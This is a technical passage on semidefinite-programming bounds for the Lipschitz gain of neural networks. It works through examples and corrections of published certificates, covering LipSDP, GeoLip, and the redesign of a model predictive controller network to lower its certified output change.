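A semidefinite programme (SDP) gives an upper bound on the gain rather than its exact value, but it can handle larger networks than exact methods. In an SDP, the unknowns appear linearly in a symmetric matrix, which must have no negative eigenvalues or, under the opposite sign convention, no positive ones. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

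Drummond and colleagues include the network's weights among the unknowns in the SDP they use to derive their three-number bound. If we hold the weights fixed, the same programme bounds γ for a network we already have.

### A network as a list of inequalities

Let Δu be the difference between two inputs u1 and u2. Let Δs_i be the resulting change in hidden unit i's input, Δz_i the change in that unit's output, and Δg the change in the network's output. The biases cancel, so in a layered network Δs is a weight matrix times the change in the previous layer, and Δg is the last weight matrix times Δz. Only the step from Δs_i to Δz_i is nonlinear.

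A slope-restricted activation, such as ReLU or tanh, makes the ratio Δz_i/Δs_i lie between 0 and 1. Then Δz_i and Δs_i − Δz_i never have opposite signs, so

Δz_i(Δs_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

This inequality is a quadratic constraint. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain how to replace a network's activation functions with the constraints they impose. Whatever we can prove from the constraints then holds for the network. The bound may be loose, because some combinations of numbers satisfy the constraints even though no pair of inputs produces them.

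The 1-norm of the output change contains absolute values, which are not quadratic. Drummond and colleagues replace them using the identity

|s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s).

With a_i = ReLU(Δg_i) and b_i = ReLU(−Δg_i), the 1-norm ‖Δg‖_1 is the sum of all the a_i and b_i, which is linear in the new quantities. ReLU is itself slope-restricted and ReLU(0) = 0, so the new quantities satisfy

a_i(Δg_i − a_i) ≥ 0 and b_i(−Δg_i − b_i) ≥ 0.

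For example, if Δg_i = −3, then a_i = 0 and b_i = 3, and both products are zero.

The last two inequalities, ε_{u,1} − ‖Δu‖_1 ≥ 0 and ε_{u,2} − ‖Δu‖_2² ≥ 0, come from the perturbation budget. The first contains absolute values again, so Drummond and colleagues write it in terms of ReLU(Δu) and ReLU(−Δu). In their paper, Lemma 4 covers the hidden units, Lemma 5 the budget and Lemma 6 the outputs.

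### Adding the inequalities up

To prove ‖Δg‖_1 ≤ γ, we multiply each inequality's left-hand side by a non-negative multiplier and add the results to ‖Δg‖_1 − γ. If the total is never positive, neither is ‖Δg‖_1 − γ, because every term we added is at least zero. Control theorists call this the S-procedure.

The total is a quadratic polynomial in the a_i, b_i, Δz_i and the input terms. We can write it as pᵀMp, where the vector p contains these quantities and the constant 1, and M is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is never positive if M has no positive eigenvalue. Drummond and colleagues require M to be negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are negative.

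The entries of M depend linearly on γ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest γ is an SDP. For the full three-number bound, we also subtract γ_{u,1}‖Δu‖_1 and γ_{u,2}‖Δu‖_2² from the polynomial and minimise a weighted sum of the three numbers.

### One ReLU unit

A simple example is g(u) = ReLU(u) with |Δu| ≤ ε. The output cannot change by more than the input does, and it changes by exactly ε when u goes from 0 to ε, so the smallest valid bound is γ = ε.

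Here Δz = Δg and Δs = Δu. We give the budget inequality ε² − Δu² ≥ 0 the multiplier T and each of the other three inequalities the multiplier 2T. The total is

a + b − γ + 2T·a(Δg − a) + 2T·b(−Δg − b) + 2T·Δg(Δu − Δg) + T(ε² − Δu²).

Completing the squares turns it into

1/(4T) + Tε² − γ − T(Δg − Δu)² − 2T(a − Δg/2 − 1/(4T))² − 2T(b + Δg/2 − 1/(4T))².

The squares only lower the total, and all three can be zero at once. The total is therefore never positive exactly when

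γ ≥ 1/(4T) + Tε².

The right-hand side is smallest at T = 1/(2ε), where both terms equal ε/2 and the bound is ε. The method is therefore exact for one unit. Other multipliers give valid but larger bounds. With ε = 1, both T = 1/4 and T = 1 give γ = 1.25 instead of 1.

Without a budget, the quadratic coefficient γ_{u,2} replaces T, and the condition becomes γ ≥ 1/(4γ_{u,2}). The earlier trade-off between an offset and a quadratic term, which holds for any network with a known gain, gives the same condition when the gain is 1.

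### What the printed matrices give

The matrices printed in the preprint give a larger bound than this calculation, for two reasons.

The first is a factor of 2 in the matrix for the outputs. A symmetric matrix contains every off-diagonal entry twice, so each of the two entries for a product such as a·Δg should hold half its coefficient. The printed matrix has the full coefficient in both places. With a multiplier t, it therefore represents t·a(2Δg − a) instead of the t·a(Δg − a) in Lemma 6. The certificate remains valid because the new expression is at least t·a² and so never negative, but the constraint is weaker than the one in the lemma.

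The second reason is that the matrix for the budget splits ‖Δu‖_2² into two halves. One half uses Δu directly, and the other uses ReLU(Δu)² + ReLU(−Δu)². The two are equal for real inputs, but the eigenvalue condition treats every entry of p as a free variable, so the ReLU entries can be zero while Δu is large. Then only half of the budget term counts.

For the single ReLU unit, the effects are as follows:

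| Matrices | Condition on γ | Smallest γ |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | γ ≥ 2/T + Tε² | 2√2·ε ≈ 2.83ε |
| Output matrix corrected | γ ≥ 1/(2T) + Tε² | √2·ε ≈ 1.41ε |
| Output matrix corrected, whole budget term on Δu | γ ≥ 1/(4T) + Tε² | ε |

A solver that insists on strictly negative eigenvalues can come arbitrarily close to these values but not reach them.

If both coefficients are zero, the first and last rows differ by a factor of 2√2 for every network, because rescaling the multipliers turns one set of conditions into the other. For the example network under a 2-norm limit of ε, the repaired matrices give γ = 3√2·ε ≈ 4.24ε, which is exact because 3√2 is the network's gain from the 2-norm to the 1-norm. The printed matrices give 12ε. K*, the product of the layers' 1-norms, gives an upper bound of 9ε under a 1-norm limit of ε.

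Drummond and colleagues' published code may not use the matrices as printed. If it does, correcting the matrices would lower the reported γ = 1,751 for the model predictive controller to about 619. That would still be about three times the limit of 200 that follows from the controller's bounds on its actions.

### Why γ cannot be zero

The last diagonal entry of M multiplies the constant 1 by itself. It equals

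T_{u,1}ε_{u,1} + T_{u,2}ε_{u,2} − γ,

where T_{u,1} and T_{u,2} are the multipliers of the two budget inequalities. All diagonal entries of a negative definite matrix are negative, so γ must exceed the sum of the first two terms, which is at least zero. The programme can therefore never return γ = 0, even for a network with a small gain.

Allowing zero eigenvalues would not help. If a matrix has no positive eigenvalue and one of its diagonal entries is zero, every entry in that row must be zero. The last row of M has a zero on the diagonal, but it also contains the entries of 1/2 that represent ‖Δg‖_1.

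We can derive a pure gain, meaning a bound with no offset, by rescaling a solution, although no single solution can certify one. Suppose the programme certifies a cap γ for input changes of 2-norm up to ε, with both coefficients and T_{u,1} at zero. If we double ε and γ and halve every multiplier, all the conditions still hold. The same works for any other factor, so the 1-norm of the output change is certified to be at most γ/ε times the 2-norm of the input change.

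This also means that the programme cannot account for saturation, because its constraints involve only differences and do not encode that the output eventually stops rising. For the network h from the discussion of offsets, γ = 1.5 is a valid cap for every budget, but the programme cannot certify a cap below 1,000ε, because that would imply a gain below the true value of 1,000. The same limitation can explain why the certified γ for the model predictive controller exceeds 200.

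### The 1-norm terms for the input have no effect

The linear coefficient γ_{u,1} and the 1-norm budget ε_{u,1} don't improve the bound either. Both enter the matrix through ReLU(Δu) and ReLU(−Δu), and no constraint ties these entries to Δu. Since the matrix condition must hold for every vector p, it must hold when the ReLU entries are zero and Δu is not. In that case, γ_{u,1} is multiplied by zero, and the 1-norm budget contributes only its constant term T_{u,1}ε_{u,1}, which increases γ.

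Any solution thus remains valid if we set both γ_{u,1} and T_{u,1} to zero. If γ_{u,1} has a positive weight in the objective, its best value is always zero. We therefore have to replace a 1-norm budget of ε with the weaker limit ‖Δu‖_2² ≤ ε². For the example network, this raises the best possible cap from 3ε to 4.24ε.

Three kinds of constraints would make the 1-norm terms useful. For a single input, write c = ReLU(Δu) and d = ReLU(−Δu):

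- the link Δu = c − d, and likewise Δg = a − b for the output;
- non-negativity of a, b, c and d, and of products such as ad and bc;
- complementarity, cd = 0 and ab = 0, because a number and its negative cannot both be positive.

For the single ReLU unit, these constraints and the slope restriction together imply

(a + b)(c + d − a − b) = 2(ad + bc) + Δg(Δu − Δg) − 4ab ≥ 0,

which is |Δg|(|Δu| − |Δg|) ≥ 0 in terms of the original quantities. Adding this inequality with the multiplier 1/ε, and the budget inequality with 1/(4ε), proves that

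|Δg| ≤ ε/2 + |Δu|/2.

So γ falls from ε to ε/2 once γ_{u,1} is 1/2. The offset still cannot be zero, because none of the new constraints can cancel the entries for ‖Δg‖_1 in the last row. Drummond and colleagues mention that ReLU satisfies further quadratic constraints, citing Richardson, Turner and Gunn, but the constraints in their own three lemmas do not include these links.

We can also avoid the loss from the 2-norm without adding constraints by letting only one input change at a time, because the 1-norm and 2-norm of such a change are equal. We run the programme once for each input j to get a gain L_j. Any change to several inputs is a sequence of single-input changes, so the output changes by at most the sum of L_j|Δu_j|, and the 1-norm gain is at most the largest L_j. For the example network, the repaired programme gives L_1 = L_2 = 3, which is the exact 1-norm gain. However, an image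 with 784 pixels requires 784 SDPs.

### LipSDP and the conversion from the 2-norm

The best-known SDP of this kind bounds the 2-norm gain. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, named it LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W and V, it looks for the smallest ρ and non-negative multipliers λ_i such that

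‖VΔz‖_2² − ρ‖Δx‖_2² + 2·Σ λ_iΔz_i(Δs_i − Δz_i) ≤ 0, with Δs = WΔx,

for all Δx and Δz. Then √ρ is an upper bound on the 2-norm gain. Both sides of the gain inequality are squared, so the polynomial has no linear terms and LipSDP needs no constant entry and no offset.

For the example network, the multipliers λ = (2, 5) work with ρ = 10. The left-hand side is then equal to

−10(Δx_1 − 0.4Δz_1 − 0.5Δz_2)² − 10(Δx_2 − 0.5Δz_2)² − 1.4Δz_1²,

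which is never positive. LipSDP therefore certifies √10 ≈ 3.16, the true 2-norm gain.

With one hidden layer, suitable multipliers always exist. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) sets them all to half the squared 2-norm of V. That value is at the boundary of the feasible range and generally fails, including for the example network. Doubling it works and gives the product of the two layers' 2-norms as a bound. The best multipliers do at least as well, so LipSDP's bound is never looser than that product.

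The 2-norm gain L_2 must be converted to give a 1-norm bound. Fazlyab and colleagues give a general formula, in which the gain from the q-norm of the input to the p-norm of the output is at most n^(1/p − 1/q)·L_2. For p = q = 1, the formula gives L_2 itself, which can be too small. For example, the function that copies one number into two outputs has a 2-norm gain of √2 but a 1-norm gain of 2. The formula's derivation is valid only if p is at most 2 and q is at least 2, so it does not cover q = 1. From 1-norm to 1-norm, the correct factor for m outputs is still √m, which gives the 4.47 found earlier for the example network.

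The repaired version of the 1-norm programme does slightly better because it can weight the outputs. For any positive weights t_i, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖Δg‖_1 ≤ √(Σ 1/t_i) · √(Σ t_iΔg_i²).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conversion by √m. With the best values of a_i and b_i, the repaired programme is equivalent to applying LipSDP to the weighted outputs and then using this conversion, with the weights chosen to minimise the product. In the example network, the best choice gives the second output twice the weight of the first. LipSDP then proves Δg_1² + 2Δg_2² ≤ 12‖Δx‖_2², and the conversion multiplies 12 by 1 + 1/2, giving a bound of √18 = 3√2 ≈ 4.24. With a single output there is nothing to weight, and the two programmes give the same bound.

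### Why the multipliers are diagonal

LipSDP assigns one multiplier to each hidden unit, so the multipliers form a diagonal matrix. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate version with an extra multiplier for every pair of hidden units. They reasoned that because all units share the same activation function, the slope restriction also applies between two units. In their experiments, this version's bounds were almost equal to a simple lower bound on the gain.

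Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that the version with pairs is wrong. The slope restriction does apply to the values of two units at one input. But the extra constraint compares how much the two units change between two inputs, and it requires

(Δz_1 − Δz_2)(Δs_1 − Δs_2 − (Δz_1 − Δz_2)) ≥ 0.

In their counterexample, the input to the first ReLU unit rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The input to the second rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. Then Δs_1 − Δs_2 = 0.5 and Δz_1 − Δz_2 = −1, so the left-hand side is −1.5. Pauli and colleagues' version of the expression is twice this one, so it should equal −3. They report −2, but the counterexample depends only on the sign.

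The consequences can be severe. Pauli and colleagues construct a network with two tanh units,

g(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Both units receive the same change, so Δs_1 − Δs_2 is always zero. The false constraint then forces Δz_1 = Δz_2, which would mean that the output never changes. LipSDP with pairs accordingly certifies any gain above zero, however small, although the slope of g reaches about 0.93. With one multiplier of 1 per unit, LipSDP certifies a gain of 1, which is valid and close to the truth.

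An upper bound close to a lower bound is not necessarily accurate, because an invalid upper bound can fall below the true gain. Drummond and colleagues use diagonal multipliers, so the error does not affect their programme. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) restricts LipSDP to diagonal multipliers for this reason, but the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still states LipSDP with the larger set.

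### A relaxation with a guaranteed accuracy

For networks with one hidden layer, another SDP has a proven limit on how loose its bound can be. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, by Wang, Prakriya and Jha, develops this SDP into a tool called GeoLip for ∞-norm input changes and networks with one output. The same relaxation also bounds the 1-norm gain if we apply it to each input separately.

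For input j, we need the largest value of ‖Md‖_1 over all vectors d of zeros and ones, where M = V·diag(W_j). This is the problem related to the cut norm that makes exact computation hard. GeoLip relaxes it in three steps:

1. Replace each 0/1 entry d_k with (x_0 + x_k)/2, where x_0 = 1 and x_k is 1 or −1.
2. Write the 1-norm as the largest sum we can get by multiplying each output by a sign s_i. The quantity to maximise is now a weighted sum of products of signs, ½·Σ M_ik·s_i(x_0 + x_k).
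3. Replace every sign with a vector of length 1 and every product with an inner product.

Signs are vectors of length 1 in one dimension, so the last step only adds possibilities, and the maximum cannot decrease. The relaxed problem is an SDP whose unknown is the matrix of all the inner products, which has 1s on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues.

For the first input of the example network, M has the rows (2, −2) and (0, 1), and the relaxed quantity is

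½·[2s_1·(x_1 − x_2) + s_2·(x_0 + x_2)].

The sum or difference of two unit vectors has length at most 2, so this is at most ½·(4 + 2) = 3. The second input also gives 3, so the relaxation returns the exact 1-norm gain.

Grothendieck's inequality, a theorem of functional analysis from the 1950s, limits the relaxation's error for a network of any size. The relaxed maximum is at most K_G times the true maximum over all activation patterns, where K_G is a constant below 1.783 whose exact value is unknown. The inequality doesn't limit the gap between the maximum over all activation patterns and the network's true gain.

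K4, the best of Pintore and Després's bounds, has no such guarantee. Suppose a network has one input that feeds n hidden units with weights of 1, and V is an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular. The largest norm over all patterns is then at most n^1.5, but K4 is at least n²/2. For n = 64, K4 is at least four times the largest norm.

Wang and colleagues also show that, for one hidden layer and one output, LipSDP with diagonal multipliers is the dual of a similar relaxation for the 2-norm, so the two have the same optimal value. That value exceeds the maximum over all patterns by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. They warn that good approximations can be much harder to find if input changes are measured in a p-norm with p below 2. The 1-norm is an exception, because treating the inputs separately preserves the factor K_G.

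The methods compare as follows on the example network. Each value is a certified upper bound on the 1-norm gain:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Printed 1-norm programme | 12 |
| Product of the layers' 1-norms, K* | 9 |
| LipSDP, converted | 4.47 |
| Repaired 1-norm programme | 4.24 |
| K4 | 4 |
| Repaired 1-norm programme, one input at a time | 3 |
| GeoLip's relaxation, one input at a time | 3 |
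| True gain | 3 |

Wang and colleagues tested GeoLip on classifiers of handwritten digits, bounding the ∞-norm gain of one output:

| Hidden layers | Largest sampled gradient | GeoLip | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 16 units | 175 | 185 | 579 |
| One layer, 256 units | 307 | 425 | 2,697 |
| Seven layers, 64 units each | 1,131 | 8,327 | 82 million |

For the smallest network, trying every activation pattern gave a maximum of 175.24, so GeoLip's bound was 6% too high. LiPopt, an earlier method based on polynomial optimisation, gave bounds of 259 and 1,012 for the first two networks and took 1,572 and 2,690 seconds per output. GeoLip took 22 and 71 seconds.

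Wang and colleagues had to extend the method for the deepest network. They work with the dual problem and use multipliers to add slope-restriction inequalities for every layer, much as Drummond and colleagues do. The constant-factor guarantee does not carry over to this version. The computation took 330 seconds and gave a bound about seven times the largest gradient they sampled.

### Tighter limits on the slopes

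All the SDPs above allow each unit any slope between 0 and 1. If the inputs stay in a small region, we can often narrow this range. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, do this for the 2-norm. If the slope of unit i lies between α_i and β_i, its quadratic constraint becomes

(Δz_i − α_iΔs_i)(β_iΔs_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

They prove that narrowing a unit's slope range never makes the bound larger. To find the ranges, they compute the value entering each unit at the centre of the region and a bound on the gain from the network's input to that unit. Multiplying this gain by the region's radius bounds how far the value can move. They then take the smallest and largest slope of the activation over that range and move on to the next layer. In their list of examples, the slope limits for ReLU are 0 and 1 whatever the range, but under the general rule both limits are 1 for a unit that is always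 on.

In the example network, consider a ball with a 2-norm radius of 0.5 around (1, −2). The first unit's input stays between 1 and 3, so its slope is always 1. The second unit's input stays within −1 ± 0.71, so its slope is always 0. When the slope limits α_i and β_i are equal, as they are here for both units, the constraint becomes −(Δz_i − α_iΔs_i)² ≥ 0. This forces Δz_i = α_iΔs_i, so the SDP is exact. LipSDP with these limits gives the local 2-norm gain of 2, which the plain conversion to the 1-norm would raise to 2.83. The repaired 1-norm programme comes arbitrarily close to the true local 1-norm gain of 2, because it can give a very large weight to the second output, which doesn't change.

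### Larger networks

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest known method with a polynomial running time, but far less scalable than multiplying norms. Ul Abdeen and colleagues find that the amount of computation in their SDP for training grows with the cube of the number of hidden units, so doubling the units requires about eight times as much computation.

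Most of the entries in LipSDP's matrix are zero, because each layer of an ordinary network interacts only with its neighbours. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use this pattern to replace the large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This gives the same bound with less computation, and the reduction is greater for deeper networks.

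Xu and Sivaranjani instead split the problem layer by layer. They eliminate the first layer from the matrix, which changes only the second layer's block, then eliminate the second layer, and so on. For given multipliers, the condition on the full matrix holds exactly when every small matrix produced by these steps is positive definite (they write the inequality with the opposite sign). The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

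The method also chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, using only the next layer's weights at each step. The final bound is still valid, but it can be larger than LipSDP's because the best multipliers for the next layer may not be the best for the whole network. The method has three versions. The most accurate solves a small SDP per layer with a multiplier for every unit, a faster one uses a single multiplier per layer, and the fastest replaces the SDPs with a formula.

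For the example network, the formula gives a 2-norm gain of 4.10, which is between LipSDP's 3.16 and the product of the layers' 2-norms, 5.52. Converting the 4.10 to the 1-norm gives 5.80, which is larger than K4.

These faster methods can also compute γ. For fixed output weights t_i, we multiply row i of the last weight matrix by √t_i, use one of these methods to bound the 2-norm gain of the modified network, and multiply the result by √(Σ 1/t_i). This gives a certified gain from the 2-norm of the input to the 1-norm of the output, which we multiply by ε to get γ. We no longer optimise the weights together with the other multipliers, but any positive weights give a valid bound, so we can try several sets and keep the smallest result.

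## Redesigning a network to lower its certified γ

If a network's certified γ is too large, we can look for a similar network with a smaller certified γ. Theorem 7 of Drummond and colleagues gives a way to do this with a single SDP. Given a trained network f, the SDP computes the weights of a new network g together with the multipliers of the certificate, keeping g's weights close to those of f and making its three-number bound as small as possible. This requires no training data because f serves as the description of the data.

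### Implicit networks and the allowed changes

The theorem covers implicit networks, in which the hidden state x appears on both sides of an equation:

x = φ(W_x x + W_u u + b), f(u) = W_{f,x} x + W_{f,u} u + b_f.

W_x connects the hidden units to each other, W_u connects the inputs to the hidden units, W_{f,x} connects the hidden units to the outputs, and W_{f,u} connects the inputs directly to the outputs. In a layered network, each hidden unit receives signals only from earlier layers, so we can compute x one layer at a time. If W_x contains loops, we have to solve the equation for x. The example network has W_x = 0, W_u = W, W_{f,x} = V and W_{f,u} = 0.

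The new network g has the same form as f, with weights Ψ_z, Ψ_u, Ψ_{g,z} and Ψ_{g,u}. Under Definition 3, g is similar to f if each weight differs from the original by no more than the tolerance for its matrix. The biases stay the same. They don't affect the certificate, so we could refit them to data after the redesign without changing γ.

### Replacing products with new unknowns

The certificate contains the slope restrictions of the hidden units, each weighted by a multiplier. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, their sum is

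Δzᵀ T(Ψ_z Δz + Ψ_u Δu − Δz) ≥ 0.

For a fixed network, this expression is linear in T. When the weights are also unknown, it contains the products TΨ_z and TΨ_u, and a limit on a product of two unknowns is generally not convex. For example, the pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) both satisfy tψ ≤ 4, but their midpoint (2.5, 2.5) does not, because its product is 6.25.

Drummond and colleagues treat each product as one new unknown, Y_z = TΨ_z and Y_u = TΨ_u. They do the same for the product of the output weights and the output multipliers T_g. The weights appear nowhere else in the certificate, so the whole matrix becomes linear in the multipliers and the Y matrices.

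The closeness limits stay linear too. Multiplying |Ψ_ij − W_ij| ≤ ε by the positive multiplier T_i gives

−εT_i ≤ Y_ij − T_iW_ij ≤ εT_i.

After the solver finishes, we recover each weight as Ψ_ij = Y_ij/T_i. For example, if the original weight is 1, the tolerance is 0.1 and the multiplier T_i is 5, then Y_ij must lie between 4.5 and 5.5. A solution of Y_ij = 4.5 gives a new weight of 0.9.

The matrix condition also guarantees that g has exactly one hidden state for every input, although this is not part of the theorem. If an input had two hidden states, their difference Δz would satisfy ΔzᵀT(Ψ_zΔz − Δz) ≥ 0, but the condition makes this expression negative for every nonzero Δz. A standard argument shows that a hidden state exists.

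The printed theorem applies the same tolerance to every entry of a matrix, including entries where f has no connection. Redesigning a layered network may therefore add weak loops between its hidden units. Setting the tolerance to zero wherever f has no connection prevents this and keeps all the constraints linear.

### Redesigning the example network

The example network is small enough to redesign by hand. We keep it layered and let every entry of W and V change by up to 0.1. Where only the second hidden unit is on, the output depends only on that unit's weights. Its two input weights must be at least 0.9, and its output weights at least 1.9 and 0.9 in absolute value. The gain from the 2-norm of the input to the 1-norm of the output is therefore at least

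(1.9 + 0.9) · 0.9 · √2 ≈ 3.56.

Moving every non-zero weight 0.1 towards zero attains this minimum. The new W has rows (1.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), and the new V has rows (0.9, −1.9) and (0, 0.9). For a 2-norm budget of ε, the γ certified by the repaired 1-norm programme falls by 16%, from 4.24ε to 3.56ε. The 1-norm gain also falls by 16%, from 3 to 2.52.

The redesign does not increase the certified safe radius, however. At (1, 1), it changes the outputs from (−2, 2) to (−1.71, 1.62), so the margin falls from 4 to 3.33. The radius is then 3.33/2.52 = 1.32, slightly less than the original 1.33. Smaller weights reduce the margin along with the gain, and the programme minimises only the output change. To judge a redesigned classifier, we therefore have to compare safe radii as well as values of γ. For a controller, the size of the output change can matter in its own right, because the outputs are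 physical actions.

### A model predictive controller as a network

Drummond and colleagues test the theorem on a model predictive controller. At each step, the controller chooses ten planned actions v by minimising

vᵀHv + 2wᵀFᵀv, subject to Gv ≤ c,

where w is the current state. H and F come from the cost and the system's dynamics, and Gv ≤ c contains the upper and lower limits on every planned action.

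This optimisation problem is exactly an implicit ReLU network, as Drummond, Baldivieso-Monasterios and Valmorbida (2024), in *Mapping back and forth between model predictive control and neural networks*, show by building on a result of Valmorbida and Hovd. Each limit i gets a non-negative number λ_i, its Lagrange multiplier, which is positive only if the limit holds the plan back. The best plan is

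v = −H⁻¹Fw − H⁻¹Gᵀλ.

The slack s = c − Gv measures the distance from each limit. For every limit, λ_i and s_i are non-negative and at least one of them is zero, which is equivalent to λ_i = ReLU(λ_i − s_i). Substituting the formula for v gives

λ = ReLU((I − GH⁻¹Gᵀ)λ − GH⁻¹Fw − c).

This has the implicit form, with λ as the hidden state.

One example is a plan with a single action v, chosen between −10 and 10 to minimise (v + w)². At w = −15, the best action without limits would be 15. If we write the upper limit as 0.1v ≤ 1, the hidden unit for that limit satisfies λ = ReLU(0.99λ + 0.5), so λ = 50. The output is then 15 − 0.1 · 50 = 10, which equals the upper limit.

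The equation in the 1-norm paper is correct, but the list of weights below it omits the minus signs in front of GH⁻¹F and c. With the signs as listed, the network would have no hidden state for any input.

Running an implicit network requires solving its equation at every step. The companion paper proposes repeating the equation a fixed number of times instead, with each repetition acting as one layer of an ordinary deep network. This introduces an error. If the error changes each output vector by at most e in the 1-norm, the certified cap rises from γ to γ + 2e.

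### The experiment

The controlled system has two state variables and one input:

w_1[k+1] = (4/3)w_1[k] − (2/3)w_2[k],
w_2[k+1] = w_1[k] + v[k].

With ten planned actions and two limits on each, the network has 20 hidden units and 660 adjustable weights. The certificate is a 47 × 47 matrix. Drummond and colleagues use the same tolerance for all four weight matrices and minimise γ with both coefficients at zero. They report the following results:

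| Weight tolerance | Behaviour of the new network |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | reproduces the controller's simulated inputs and states, including the input limits |
| 10⁻¹ | no longer reproduces the response or the input limits |
| about 0.3 | outputs zero for every state |

γ falls as the tolerance grows. Even at a small tolerance, where the network still reproduces the controller, γ is 560, compared with 1,751 for the controller. At a tolerance of about 0.3, γ drops suddenly, because the most robust network possible is one that always outputs zero, which Drummond and colleagues acknowledge is not particularly useful.

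The input limits disappear because none of the controller's hidden-to-output weights, −H⁻¹Gᵀ, exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. A tolerance of 10⁻¹ therefore allows the programme to set them all to zero, which makes the network linear and unable to enforce any limit. No network within the tolerance has a smaller certified γ than the best linear one, because the certificate must also cover activations with zero slope, for which only the direct weights affect how the output changes. For the first planned action, the direct weights are about 0.25 and −0.49, so at the state (0, −50) a linear network within the tolerance would set this action to at least 19.6, about twice the limit.

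By the same argument, the collapse to zero should occur at a tolerance of 0.49 rather than the reported 0.3, because the programme cannot remove the direct weight of −0.49 at a smaller tolerance. The difference might come from coarse steps between the tested tolerances, or from code that differs from the printed system.

### Comparing γ with the input limits

The lower γ does not show that the new network is more robust than the controller. The controller's limits cap its total output change at 200, which is below both its certified γ of 1,751 and the new network's 560. We know only that the new network's worst case is at most 560, so it could be larger or smaller than the controller's.

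The cap of 200 assumes the network has ten outputs. The companion paper confirms this, since its network outputs one action for each step of the plan. The 1-norm paper lists the planned inputs from v[k] to v[k+N], which would make eleven, but the last would not affect the cost. The controller carries out only the first of the ten planned actions, which can change by at most 20. The certified bound of 560 is 28 times that amount.

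If the published code uses the printed matrices, the correction described earlier would lower the new network's γ to about 198, just below the controller's cap. Clipping the new network's outputs to the range from −10 to 10 is a simpler way to get a cap of 200. Clipping never increases the difference between two outputs, so the certificate remains valid.

The printed matrix condition has no solution for the original controller, so the value of 1,751 must come from a relaxed condition, the solver's numerical tolerance or some other calculation. Each planned action has one hidden unit for its upper limit and one for its lower limit. If both rise by the same amount, their effects cancel and the slope-restriction expression is exactly zero, but the condition requires it to be negative. Allowing the weights to change by any positive tolerance removes this obstacle, because the programme can then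 slightly reduce each hidden unit's feedback weight on itself.

Much of the reported drop in the bound, from 1,751 to 560, may come from a tighter certificate rather than a more robust controller. If the new network reproduces the controller for every state, their largest output changes must be almost the same, and the whole drop could come from the tighter certificate.

### Nearby weights and nearby outputs

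The weight tolerances in Definition 3 do not imply its further claim that g(u) ≈ f(u) for every input u. An error of ε in each of a hidden unit's incoming weights can shift the unit's input by ε‖u‖_1, which grows without limit as u grows. In the redesigned example network, every weight is within 0.1 of the original, but at the input (100, 100) the outputs change from (−200, 200) to (−171, 162).

Loops make the problem worse. In the controller's network, every hidden unit feeds back to itself with a weight between 0.99 and 1. In the example with a single planned action, lowering this weight from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the hidden state from 50 to 25 and raises the action from 10 to 12.5, which violates the limit. Lowering it by 10⁻⁵ instead raises the action only to 10.005. This sensitivity is why the controller needs such a small tolerance.

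Drummond and colleagues say that their definition of similarity has limitations and that the output bounds of Li and colleagues might improve on it. They use the simpler definition because it worked well in their experiment and keeps the problem convex. Once the new weights are fixed, we can still check accuracy with the SDP that Drummond and colleagues published in 2022, which can bound the difference between the network's first action and the controller's over a box of states.

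A bound on output differences does not prove that the controlled system is stable, and Drummond and colleagues do not claim it does. If the bound consists only of an offset, it cannot even show that two runs of the system approach each other.

The simulations are also a weak test of stability, because the system would settle even with the network that always outputs zero. Without control, its state shrinks by a factor of √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 per step on average, so it would fall to roughly 2% of its initial size after the 20 simulated steps. An unstable system would be a more demanding test.

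### The same redesign in the 2-norm

The same substitution also works in the 2-norm, although Drummond and colleagues attribute the convexity of their method mainly to the 1-norm. They argue that a 2-norm bound would involve products of unknowns, so the results would be only locally optimal.

For an implicit network, LipSDP's condition for a 2-norm gain of √ρ becomes

‖Δg‖_2² − ρ‖Δu‖_2² + 2ΔzᵀT(Ψ_zΔz + Ψ_uΔu − Δz) ≤ 0

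for all Δu and Δz. Setting Y_z = TΨ_z and Y_u = TΨ_u removes the products with T, as before. The remaining difficulty is ‖Δg‖_2², which contains squares of the unknown output weights.

A Schur complement removes these squares by making the matrix larger. For any symmetric matrix P and any matrix R, P + RᵀR has no positive eigenvalue exactly when the matrix with the block rows (P, Rᵀ) and (R, −I) has none. For single numbers, −p + r² ≤ 0 holds exactly when the matrix with the rows (−p, r) and (r, −1) has no positive eigenvalue. In this larger matrix, r appears only linearly.

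Applied to the gain condition, this gives a matrix with three block rows:

(−ρI, Y_uᵀ, Ψ_{g,u}ᵀ)
(Y_u, Y_z + Y_zᵀ − 2T, Ψ_{g,z}ᵀ)
(Ψ_{g,u}, Ψ_{g,z}, −I)

If this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the network's 2-norm gain is at most √ρ. Every entry is linear in the unknowns ρ, T, Y_z, Y_u, Ψ_{g,z} and Ψ_{g,u}. The closeness limits for the hidden weights are the same as in Theorem 7, and those for the output weights are already linear. Solving a single SDP therefore also finds the nearby network with the smallest certified 2-norm gain.

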